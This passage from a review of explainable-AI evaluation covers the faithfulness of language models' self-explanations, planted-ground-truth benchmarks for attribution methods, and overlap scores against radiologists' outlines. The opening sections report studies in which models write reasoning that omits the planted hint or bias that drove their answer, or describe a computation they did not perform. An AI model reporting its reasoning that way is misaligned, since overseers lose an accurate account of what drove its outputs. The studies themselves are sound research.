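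Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, created a position effect much like the one in the stockings experiment. They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models chose (A) more often on the new questions and wrote reasoning that supported it. Across the biases the researchers tried, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now several generations old.

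Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether this reasoning records the real causes of the answers. They added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both figures are well above one in 426, but the reasoning still left out a known cause in most cases.

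A self-report can also describe a process that didn't take place, which is different from leaving out a cause. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the total, while a parallel path works out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it output the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

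That account is partly right, because the network does combine the final digits, but the researchers found no sign of the carrying step. Their own description is an approximation, because they traced the paths in a simplified replacement for the network and checked parts of the result by intervening on the original. It is still much better evidence about the computation than the model's answer, which resembles the explanation in an arithmetic textbook.

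In these tests, researchers plant a cause of their choosing. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, instead examined explanations of a practical task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. On ten datasets, they asked three language models to explain their answers in two ways, by scoring each part of the records for its contribution to the answer and by proposing a change that would reverse the answer.

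An explanation that names a change that would alter a model's output is easy to test. Suppose a model outputs "match" for two camera records, with the explanation that a different sensor size would have changed the output to "no match". If an experimenter edits the sensor size, runs the model again and still gets "match", the explanation was wrong. Teofili and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own outputs were often unstable, weakly faithful and inconsistent with evidence from such changes. Separate explanation methods, which query the model many times, were significantly more trustworthy but required far more computation.

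*From Plausible to Actionable* gives three reasons to expect poor self-reports from language models: they have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, asking for an explanation may alter the decision, and they may give misleading reasons because they tend to flatter or invent. Asking for an explanation may also alter a human annotator's decision. The claim about access is empirical, and some recent experiments count against it.

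The paper also gives reasons to doubt the tests. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change an answer. Models may also answer from what they learned in training and still predict a sentiment after an experimenter deletes every word that expresses one.

Running the model repeatedly deals with the first of these difficulties. Suppose a model chooses answer C in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 runs with it. The hint then accounts for about 80 − 20 = 60 of the answers. If 15 of the 80 explanations mention the hint, then at most 15 / 60, or a quarter, of the answers it caused came with an explanation that named it. An answer that stays the same after words are deleted is not always a problem for the test either, because, as the paper notes, it is evidence against an explanation that credits those words.

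### Planted preferences and planted concepts

In some experiments, models have reported more accurately on their own choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats, using randomly generated weights for attributes like natural light and quiet surroundings. They then asked the models how much each attribute counted. The answers matched these weights much more closely than chance would predict. Training the models on accurate reports made their answers more accurate still, including for decisions outside that training.

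Random weights make this a good test, because a model can't infer them from common beliefs about what people want in a flat. Morris also led the study of human renters, which has a very similar design. However, the models might have learned a general description of their new preferences during training, which would let them report those preferences without observing any particular decision.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a second model as the observer. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. Like the human choosers, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the observer did on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones.

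The most direct test so far changes a model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, added it to the network while the model processed an unrelated prompt, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best-performing models tested, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable settings. False alarms were very rare in control trials without an injection. The model also sometimes reported an injection before the concept had appeared in its text, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

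Lindsey also ran something close to a choice-blindness experiment. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's earlier reply and asked whether the word was intended. The model usually answered that it was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes gave a reason. The answer therefore depended partly on the model's internal state, which is evidence of some access to that state. Any reason it gave was still false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

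A detection rate of 20 per cent with almost no false alarms is far above chance but too low to rely on. It does show that "models have no access to their own processes" is too strong as a general claim. Readers can't tell from a report's text whether it draws on that access or only repeats what people usually write.

### Testing a report on the process

A self-report is best treated as a hypothesis about the decision process. Anyone can test it on a model by editing the question, as with the sensor size. Testing it on a person is harder because people remember the first question when they hear the second, but experimenters can compare groups, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

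The words that annotators highlight in a text can be enough for a person to label it without being the words a model used. Herrewijnen and colleagues report studies in which people who saw only the highlighted words could still label the text accurately. In other research, the same kind of highlights scored poorly on faithfulness measures calculated with models.

Treating reports this way also makes poor ones useful. Teofili and colleagues built Ellmer, a system that takes a model's self-explanation as a first guess about which parts of the records matter and starts from that guess when testing changes to the records. Its explanations were about as good as those of the expensive methods, and in the best case cost about a tenth as much.

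## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known beforehand

Researchers can test an explanation with much less guesswork when they have chosen the cause themselves. Planted ground truth is a decision rule that experimenters build or train into a model so that they know the correct explanation beforehand. They can then score an explanation without asking anyone which parts of the input look relevant. For example, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained random weights into GPT-4o.

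These experiments may still score an explanation by its overlap with a reference region, but the region comes from how the experimenters built the model or its data rather than from an annotator. This works only if the model uses the planted rule, which the experimenters have to check by intervening.

### Writing the rule into the model

The most direct way to know the correct explanation beforehand is to write the classifier by hand instead of training it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes earlier work that used hand-written rules as classifiers. For example, the whole classifier might be "reject if income is below £20,000 and the applicant has missed a payment". Anyone can see that only income and missed payments matter, and changing the applicant's age confirms that age has no effect.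 But this classifier has no internal units or gradients, so it can test only explanation methods that work from inputs and outputs.

Tracr, a tool that researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". It first marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, then averages the marks. For the string "axbx" the marks are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the last output is 2/4 = 0.5. To check the compiled network, an experimenter can keep the same input but change the second mark to 0 in the units that should hold it. The last output should then fall to 1/4 = 0.25. If it does, those units hold the mark and the averaging step reads it.

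Compiled weights look different from trained ones because the compiler gives each quantity its own place in the network, while training tends to spread a computation over many units. The small transformers in InterpBench, a 2024 collection, were trained to follow chosen programs in an attempt to reduce this difference. The training uses interventions that would normally test whether a network follows a program. The experimenters repeatedly swap internal values between two inputs and penalise the network when its output differs from the one expected under the program. They also penalise it when changing units outside the planned circuit affects the output.

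### Generating data with a known informative part

Experimenters can also train a model in the ordinary way but control its data. CLEVR-XAI uses computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, each with a question such as "What colour is the small cylinder?" The program that draws the scene records which pixels belong to the cylinder, and these serve as the reference. To check that the network uses those pixels, experimenters can recolour the cylinder, which should change the answer, and then another object, which should not. Without such a check, the reference shows only what someone needs to look at to answer the question, and the network might have found another way.

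Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want a reference that shows what influences the trained model. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of cartoon birds that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023. A program assembles each bird from parts such as a beak, wings, feet and a tail, and the combination of parts determines which of 50 classes it belongs to.

To find out what a network trained on these birds uses, an experimenter removes one part, such as the beak, fills in the background behind it and runs the network again. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a change in the output is much less likely to come from the image being unfamiliar than when a grey square covers part of the image.

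### Altering real photographs

Real photographs contain many patterns that experimenters did not put there, which makes it harder to plant a known one. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images of each combination of 10 objects and 10 scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so a dog gives no information about the scene. An explanation method should therefore give the dog less importance in the scene network than in the object network.

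To check this, they removed either the objects or the scenes and measured accuracy again.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Scene replaced by grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy, so each network appears to depend on what its label describes. Among the methods Yang and Kim tested, GradCAM, which maps where a network's late layers respond to a class, and TCAV, which scores whole concepts such as "dog", best distinguished the two networks. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels, tended to produce similar heatmaps however important the objects were. Yang and Kim also designed patches that looked like a dog but barely changed a network's output. In over 80 per cent of cases, most methods other than GradCAM and plain gradients gave the patch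 much more importance than the pixels it covered.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object to this check because photographs with grey backgrounds were unlike the images the networks were trained on, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy. They obtained a guarantee without such images by corrupting the labels.

They collected photographs of similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and switched it to the other species otherwise. A network that uses only the original photograph can then expect an accuracy of at most:

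highest accuracy without the planted feature = the larger of r and 1 − r

With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the limit on accuracy is 50 per cent. The researchers then altered every photograph that now had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that reaches 95 per cent accuracy must be using the alteration, because the chance of correctly guessing at least 190 of 200 random labels is less than 1 in 10^43.

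One study trained 100 networks on photographs with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a strip of shifted colour and a strip of noise. Seventy networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, nearly all the importance in a heatmap should fall on the altered region, but none of the five heatmap methods tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40 per cent of the photograph, SHAP placed 69 per cent of the importance there on average, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random heatmap.

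Heatmaps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although absence was just as informative. An image without a watermark belongs to the other class, so the correct explanation for that prediction is the empty patch where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore include every region that any of the alterations could affect. They argue that earlier benchmarks left out such regions and so sometimes rejected correct explanations.

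The researchers did the same with beer reviews, giving them random labels and then changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Networks learned this rule with over 97 per cent accuracy. Many researchers treat a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to an internal average, as an explanation. In the first network, the articles received 8.6 per cent of the attention, close to their 7.9 per cent share of the text, so someone reading the weights would probably have missed that the decision depended entirely on these words.

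Models that select some words and classify from those alone did much better, and their selections were nearly perfect in most cases. But when the researchers planted the rule in only one half of each review and filled the other half with uninformative grammatical articles, the models sometimes selected the uninformative articles and missed useful ones.

### A 2026 test of nine methods

In the constructions above, the designers mostly decide in advance which region is correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure the reference on the trained model, using the bird parts. For each part j of an input x, they calculate:

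true contribution of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Suppose a network gives a bird's correct class a score of 0.9. Removing the beak lowers this to 0.2, removing the tail lowers it to 0.8, and removing any other part changes nothing. The beak contributes 0.7 and the tail 0.1, or 87.5 and 12.5 per cent of the total. The main score for an explanation compares these shares with the ones the explanation assigns and adds up the smaller of each pair. An explanation that divides the importance equally between beak and tail would get 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and a perfect one would get 1.

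This works even if the network is inaccurate. If the network doesn't use the beak, the beak's true contribution is 0, whatever the designers intended. This matters because the three models in the study varied in quality. Their F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and reach 1 for perfect classification, were 0.89, 0.63 and 0.98.

The first model classified black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second received each silhouette as a series of up to 1,251 numbers, the distances from the bird's centre to successive points on its outline. To remove a wing from the series, the researchers removed the wing from the picture and traced the outline again. The third model used a table with three features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The mean similarity scores are below, with a dash for each combination the researchers did not test.

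| Method | How it works | Silhouettes | Outlines as series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Hides random areas many times | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to altered copies | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | Estimates Shapley values from samples | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP, regions | Shapley values for stretches of a series | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | The same, with a sliding window | – | 0.424 | – |
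| Gradient | Measures sensitivity to tiny changes | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares internal activity with a baseline | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline and the input | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LORE | Derives rules from similar cases | – | – | 0.784 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently faithful across the three kinds of data. The silhouette results support this, although the differences between methods there are small compared with the variation from image to image (the standard deviation for Integrated Gradients was 0.430). A second measure, which checks whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones, reverses part of the ranking. LIME scored 0.932 on it, while the plain gradient scored 0.500, the same as a random heatmap. The researchers attribute this to LIME's first step, which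 separates the bird from the background. LIME found the bird but often not the parts that the network used. Comparing its heatmap with an outline of the whole bird would not reveal that error.

Some of the low scores may reflect the settings more than the methods. KernelSHAP used 25 samples for each silhouette, while LIME used 1,500. On the outlines, KernelSHAP treated every point as a separate feature and compared it with a very small reference set, which the researchers suggest may explain its score of 0.007.

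The gradient's 0.980 on the table also needs care. The table has no parts to delete, so the researchers "removed" a feature by lowering it one step, or 0.01. A change that small is almost a direct measurement of the slope, which is what the gradient method reports. The rule behind the labels shows how much this choice matters. The label is 1 when this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 × sin(90° × x1) + 0.25 × sin(90° × x2) + 0.125 × sin(90° × x3)

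If all three features equal 1, the sum is 0.875. Lowering x1 to 0.99 reduces the sum only to about 0.8749, but setting x1 to 0 reduces it to 0.375 and reverses the label. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline of 0, so they measure something closer to the effect of setting x1 to 0. Their lower scores show that they disagree with a one-step test, but they could still be right about the network.

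Deleting one part at a time also has the weakness seen with the bank's OR rule. If a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify it, deleting either one alone doesn't change the model's output, so both get a true contribution of 0.

### When the model ignores the planted rule

Even when designers choose the correct explanation in advance, the model may have learned to rely on something else. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer examined this problem in graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). In such tests, designers plant a motif, a small pattern of linked items, and expect the explanation to mark it. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which builds on their work, points out that a motif is the wrong reference for a model that does not rely on it.

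One cause is redundant evidence. Suppose experimenters plant a black square of 100 pixels in every photograph labelled "cat" and leave the "dog" photographs alone. Their editing program also slightly brightens the bottom row of every photograph it edits, which nobody notices. Let x1 = 1 if the square is present and x2 = 1 if the bottom row is bright. In the training data, x1 and x2 always agree with the label, so a model that uses either one will be perfectly accurate. Training happens to produce:

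f(x1, x2) = x2

The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so a faithful heatmap marks the 224 pixels of the bottom row and none of the square:

overlap score = 0 / (100 + 224 − 0) = 0

A heatmap that marked the square would score 1 even though the square has no effect on the output, and two edits would expose the mistake.

| Photograph | Expected output if the model used the square | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
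| Square and bright row | 1 | 1 |
| Square removed, row still bright | 0 | 1 |
| Square present, row darkened | 1 | 0 |

Random labels would not have prevented this, because the program adds both marks after the labels are fixed. Zhou and colleagues' practice of including every altered pixel would help if the experimenters compare the photographs before and after editing and find the bright row.

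Some models trained on published benchmark data can classify images correctly without the feature planted as the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues put photographs of dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and took the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate with either the background or the animal alone. In one version of BAM, a dog appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent, so the network used the dog but could usually recognise the forest without it.

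A model can also learn only part of a rule. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* describes one such problem, caused by bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its scores. A network that must tell graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B can give class A a constant score of 1, and give class B a score of 2 if it finds motif B and 0 otherwise. It then classifies every graph correctly without looking for motif A. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) discusses this paper and says that an explanation method will not find motif A, because the network doesn't use it.

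The same account lists other problems. A poorly trained network may not have learned the motif, so a faithful method will miss it and be wrongly penalised. A trivial procedure that marks an item's nearest neighbours may earn an undeserved high score by finding the motif without using the network. Faber and colleagues designed three new sets of graphs to avoid these problems.

A popular planted motif is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the whole house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square alone and the triangle alone. An explanation that marked only the triangle would lose points for leaving out the rest of the house, although the triangle may have been enough to produce the prediction. The paper proposes using as the reference the smallest motif that produces the prediction in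 the network being tested.

A reference fixed in advance still seems to work well enough for some comparisons. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored methods by whether the part they marked was necessary for the prediction and sufficient to reproduce it. On three datasets with ground-truth explanations, these scores ranked the methods much as agreement with the ground truth did. This supports those rankings, but they are based on averages over many graphs, so the reference for any one graph could still be wrong.

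### How much correctness helps people

When researchers know the correct explanation, they can also make explanations wrong by an exact amount and see what people learn from them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this with 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They trained no model, which avoided the problem of failed planting. Each person saw wavy lines that an "AI" had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley, among random peaks and valleys of similar size.

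A heatmap over the line highlighted the stretch the decision depended on. The researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the true stretch, and each participant saw only one of these levels. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

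| Overlap with the true stretch | Mean share of correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, with no meaningful difference between the two lower levels. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent overlap, below which hardly anyone works out the rule. No participant at 70 or 55 per cent overlap predicted more than 75 per cent of the decisions correctly.

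Even with a fully correct heatmap, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, and many of the others were close to guessing. The heatmap showed where to look, but people still had to notice that peaks and valleys mattered. Only 12 of the 23 good predictors described the right pattern afterwards.

Participants' impressions were a poor guide to the quality of the explanation. At full overlap, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent at 55 per cent overlap. The ratings were related to actual performance only when the heatmap was fully correct. Asking these participants whether the explanations made sense would have shown only a modest difference between correct heatmaps and seriously wrong ones.

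The study used only one simple rule and one kind of error. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether a misplaced highlight is worse than no explanation. The simulated AI always classified the lines correctly, so participants never had to accept a correct explanation of a wrong decision.

### From planted rules to large models

Experimenters plant rules they can write down, such as "there is a watermark" or "the graph contains a house". A large model trained on ordinary data may combine thousands of weak clues, and a method that finds a single strong clue may do badly on such a model. Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM does not guarantee success on real photographs. They argue that failure is more informative, since a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. That is reasonable as long as the model used the planted feature and the test measured what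 the method was designed to show.

Tests on graphs give some evidence that good results on synthetic benchmarks do not transfer to other tasks. *GraphFramEx* compared explanation methods and found that personalised PageRank performed best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based methods did better on tasks with complex graphs. Personalised PageRank scores items by how closely they are linked to the item being explained and does not use the model at all, so its success suggests that the planted answers were easy to guess from the graph. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* generated test graphs in a way designed to avoid the problems that Faber and colleagues had found, but leading methods still failed when the correct explanation included many items and links.

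Experimenters have also planted preferences in a large model, GPT-4o, but there they know only the part they added. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. The developer trains a similar model that must use a known feature, then checks whether the chosen method highlights it. A hospital could do this by adding a watermark to its own scans. The result would apply more directly to the hospital's model than a score on cartoon birds. However, a real shortcut might be fainter than the watermark, and Zhou and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed faint alterations.

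## What comparisons with human annotations measure

Many hospitals already hold scans on which radiologists have outlined a tumour or an infected patch of lung. Comparing a heatmap with such an outline takes much less work than planting a watermark and training a network to use it. The comparison gives an overlap score, but factors unrelated to the explanation method can also raise or lower that score.

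### Two causes of one score

The causal diagram in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* has one arrow from the model to the explanation and another from the explanation method to the explanation. If f is the model, g the explanation method and x the image, then:

explanation = g(f, x)

overlap score = similarity between g(f, x) and the human mask

Changing either f or g can change the score, so a low score, like the heatmap on the flower, can come from a fault in either one. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, repeats a warning about this from Gilpin and colleagues.

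Jin, Li and Hamarneh have some data on how much the model and task matter. They trained five networks to grade brain tumours from MRI scans and five to classify knee lesions, and applied the same twelve explanation methods to both tasks. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted features that fell inside a human outline of the lesion. Plausibility was significantly higher on the brain task, and a method's score on one task only moderately predicted its score on the other. They suggest the knee task was harder, since the knee networks were 70 per cent accurate and the brain networks 89 per cent. The size of the outlines could also matter, since even a random heatmap scores higher against a larger outline.

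Jin, Li and Hamarneh also claim that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is given. This does not mean that the two are unrelated. Suppose an explanation method tosses a coin for each of 100 photographs of bees to decide whether to mark the insect or the flower, while annotators always mark the insect.

| What the model used | Heatmaps on the insect that are faithful | Heatmaps on the flower that are faithful |
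|---|---|---|
| The insect in 80 photographs, the flower in 20 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| The insect in 20 photographs, the flower in 80 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

For the model in the upper row, a plausible heatmap is faithful four times out of five, so plausibility and faithfulness are related across the set. For the model in the lower row, the relation is reversed. To use plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, an evaluator therefore has to know what the model mostly uses, which is what the heatmap is meant to show.

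The independence claim concerns explanations that are already fixed. All 50 heatmaps on the insect are equally plausible, so the overlap score can't separate the faithful ones from the rest. Even then, the claim holds only if nothing else connects the annotator's reasons with the model's process. For example, the annotator and the model might both rely on the flower in a blurred photograph and on the insect in a sharp one. The same heatmap on the insect would then be both plausible and faithful for the sharp photograph, but neither for the blurred one.

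### What improves when the score goes up

Developers can raise an overlap score by changing the model, the explanation method or both. If they change only the model, by training it to use the features that people use, a higher score can reflect better learning. Jin, Li and Hamarneh regard this as legitimate. If they change only the method, the explanations look more agreeable but the model has learned nothing new. Choosing the most plausible of several existing methods has the same effect, and Jin and colleagues count it as a form of tuning.

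When developers tune the model and the explanation method together, they can't tell from the score alone which one improved. Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept joint tuning if the model's learning drives it, meaning that plausibility doesn't rise faster than the quality of the predictions. This condition is sensible but hard to apply literally, because overlap with a mask and the probability of a correct prediction have no common scale.

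Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, tested how far the score can move while the explanation method stays the same. They trained a network to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays, then trained it further with a penalty added to the usual one for wrong labels:

total penalty = penalty for wrong labels + squared difference between the heatmap and the mask

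This pushes the heatmap towards the region that radiologists outlined. For another copy of the network, they inverted the mask to push the heatmap out of it. They used GradCAM throughout and measured the hit rate, the share of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the outline. The two findings below are atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the area around the heart.

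| Network | Atelectasis: AUC | Atelectasis: hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained towards the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

An evaluator would judge GradCAM excellent at finding an enlarged cardiomediastinum if they tested it only on the middle network, and useless if they tested it only on the last. Comparing the networks' accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because both detect the condition equally well.

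Baniecki and colleagues conclude that comparisons with human masks mainly evaluate the combination of model and method, and the table supports this. They also suggest that the overlap can measure how well the model itself locates the right features. That is harder to conclude, because the network could reduce the extra penalty for a mismatched heatmap in two ways. It could start to rely on the outlined region, or it could adjust its weights so that GradCAM highlighted that region while the prediction still depended on something else. Baniecki and colleagues cite earlier work by Heo, Joo and Moon, who changed heatmaps without a drop in performance. Covering the outlined region and measuring the AUC again would have helped to distinguish the two possibilities, but the experiment did not include this test.

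The effect was smaller and less regular in their wider experiment, which paired three kinds of network with four other explanation methods. The share of a heatmap's importance that fell inside the mask differed by about 0 to 0.17 between the network trained towards the mask and the one trained away from it. The two networks with the largest difference had AUCs of 0.724 and 0.723. In some other pairs, the network trained away from the mask performed much worse, in one case with an AUC of 0.605 compared with 0.759. For layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes importance backwards through the network, the training mostly did not move the heatmaps. Each network was trained from a single random starting point, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

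### A dispute over radiologists' outlines

The masks in these experiments came from a benchmark that Saporta and colleagues published in 2022, in which expert radiologists outlined the areas matching ten kinds of label on 902 chest X-rays. Popular explanation methods, including GradCAM, located these areas poorly. According to Baniecki and colleagues, Saporta's team concluded that doctors can't rely on these methods to interpret networks in medical imaging.

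Baniecki and colleagues reply that the networks may be at fault. They cite *Agree to Disagree*, a 2022 study by another group, which found inconsistent explanations across networks of the same design and attributed the inconsistency to the networks rather than the explanation methods. They also cite Makino and colleagues, who found that networks and people relied on different features in a medical imaging task. Even a faithful heatmap might therefore miss the outline.

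Both sides could be partly right, and collecting more outlines would not settle the question. The low scores do justify a weaker conclusion that matters in a clinic. A doctor who expects the heatmap to show where the disease is will often look in the wrong place, whichever part of the system is responsible.

Some heatmaps hardly depend on the network. In their 2018 sanity checks, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything the network had learned. The heatmaps from some methods barely changed. Such heatmaps would keep much the same overlap score, so even a network that can't recognise anything could get a high one. In the X-ray experiment by Baniecki and colleagues, by contrast, the hit rate went from 0.93 to 0.00 while the method and the accuracy stayed the same. An overlap score may depend heavily on the network or hardly at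 all, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

These experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and their networks are old by current standards. But the problem they expose comes from the formula for the score, so replacing f with a newer network would not change it.

### Plausibility and understanding

Researchers who keep plausibility as a goal usually do so for the benefit of the person reading the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues list it among the goals of explanations because it improves acceptance and makes explanations easier to interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further, arguing that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and that intelligibility requires plausibility because plausibility is important to how people make sense of things.

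Jin, Li and Hamarneh reply with an example about bees and flies. They divide understanding into three steps: how the explanation picks out a feature from the image, what that feature is, and how it leads to the label. A heatmap works well when it highlights the part a person would have marked, because the viewer can supply the missing steps from memory. When it highlights an unexpected part, the viewer has to guess them. Adding a sentence that describes the highlighted feature lets the viewer follow the explanation, even though nobody would have marked that part. The three argue that plausible features are sufficient for understanding but not necessary.

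They also doubt that understanding rises steadily with the score. An increase in overlap from 0.1 to 0.4 may leave the heatmap just as ambiguous.

The example seems to show that plausibility isn't a strict prerequisite, if plausibility means agreement with a human rationale. *Towards a Unified Framework* may use the term more broadly, for example to mean that an explanation makes sense to its reader at all. An explanation that made no sense to anyone would be useless. But an overlap score doesn't measure that broader quality, since a surprising feature can make sense once someone describes it.

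### Do people accept what looks plausible?

A doctor who sees a convincing heatmap has to decide whether it should make her more willing to accept the prediction. Jin, Li and Hamarneh studied whether convincing heatmaps do have this effect on doctors. They used data from 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded tumours in 25 MRI scans with an AI suggestion and a heatmap, and rated the plausibility of each heatmap from 0 to 10.

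| Neurosurgeon's final answer | Decisions | Mean plausibility | Median plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Different from the AI's | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

The gap is large and statistically significant. It remained after an adjustment for scan difficulty, which matters because easy scans might produce both good heatmaps and general agreement.

There are two problems with reading it as an effect of plausibility. First, a neurosurgeon may have agreed with the AI because she had reached the same answer herself, and Jin, Li and Hamarneh point out that the data can't distinguish this from accepting the suggestion. They think this makes the effect look smaller than it is. Second, the influence may run the other way, because someone who already believes that a tumour is high-grade may judge a heatmap more favourably when it comes with that answer. To rule this out,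 an experimenter would have to show different heatmaps with the same scan and the same suggestion to doctors chosen at random.

If plausible heatmaps do encourage doctors to accept predictions, it would help if they went with correct predictions, but the evidence that they do is weak. In a separate computational test, which used outlines of lesions instead of doctors' ratings, Jin, Li and Hamarneh found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions. In another analysis, of 16 explanation methods, they report correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the decision. If these are ordinary linear correlations, plausibility accounts for about 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in quality (the squares of the correlations). A doctor who used the heatmap's plausibility to decide which predictions to trust would therefore often be wrong.

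### Misleading explanations

Jin, Li and Hamarneh call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) use the term "white box paradox" for the danger that such explanations will persuade people to trust bad advice.

A small calculation from Jin, Li and Hamarneh shows how choosing a method by its plausibility can increase the number of wrong predictions that people accept. Suppose that a model is 90 per cent accurate, and that doctors accept an extra 5 per cent of its predictions when they see the more plausible of two kinds of heatmap. If plausibility has nothing to do with correctness, then 10 per cent of these extra acceptances are mistakes:

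0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 5 more wrong predictions accepted in every 1,000 cases

The calculation leaves out what the doctors would have done otherwise. In 1,000 cases, doctors accept 50 more of the model's answers, of which 45 are correct. If they would have got 40 of those 50 cases right without the model, accepting its answers gives 5 more correct diagnoses. More misleading explanations can therefore accompany better results, as long as the model is better than the people who use it. Different patients would be harmed, though, and the explanations would have given their doctors a convincing reason for the mistake.

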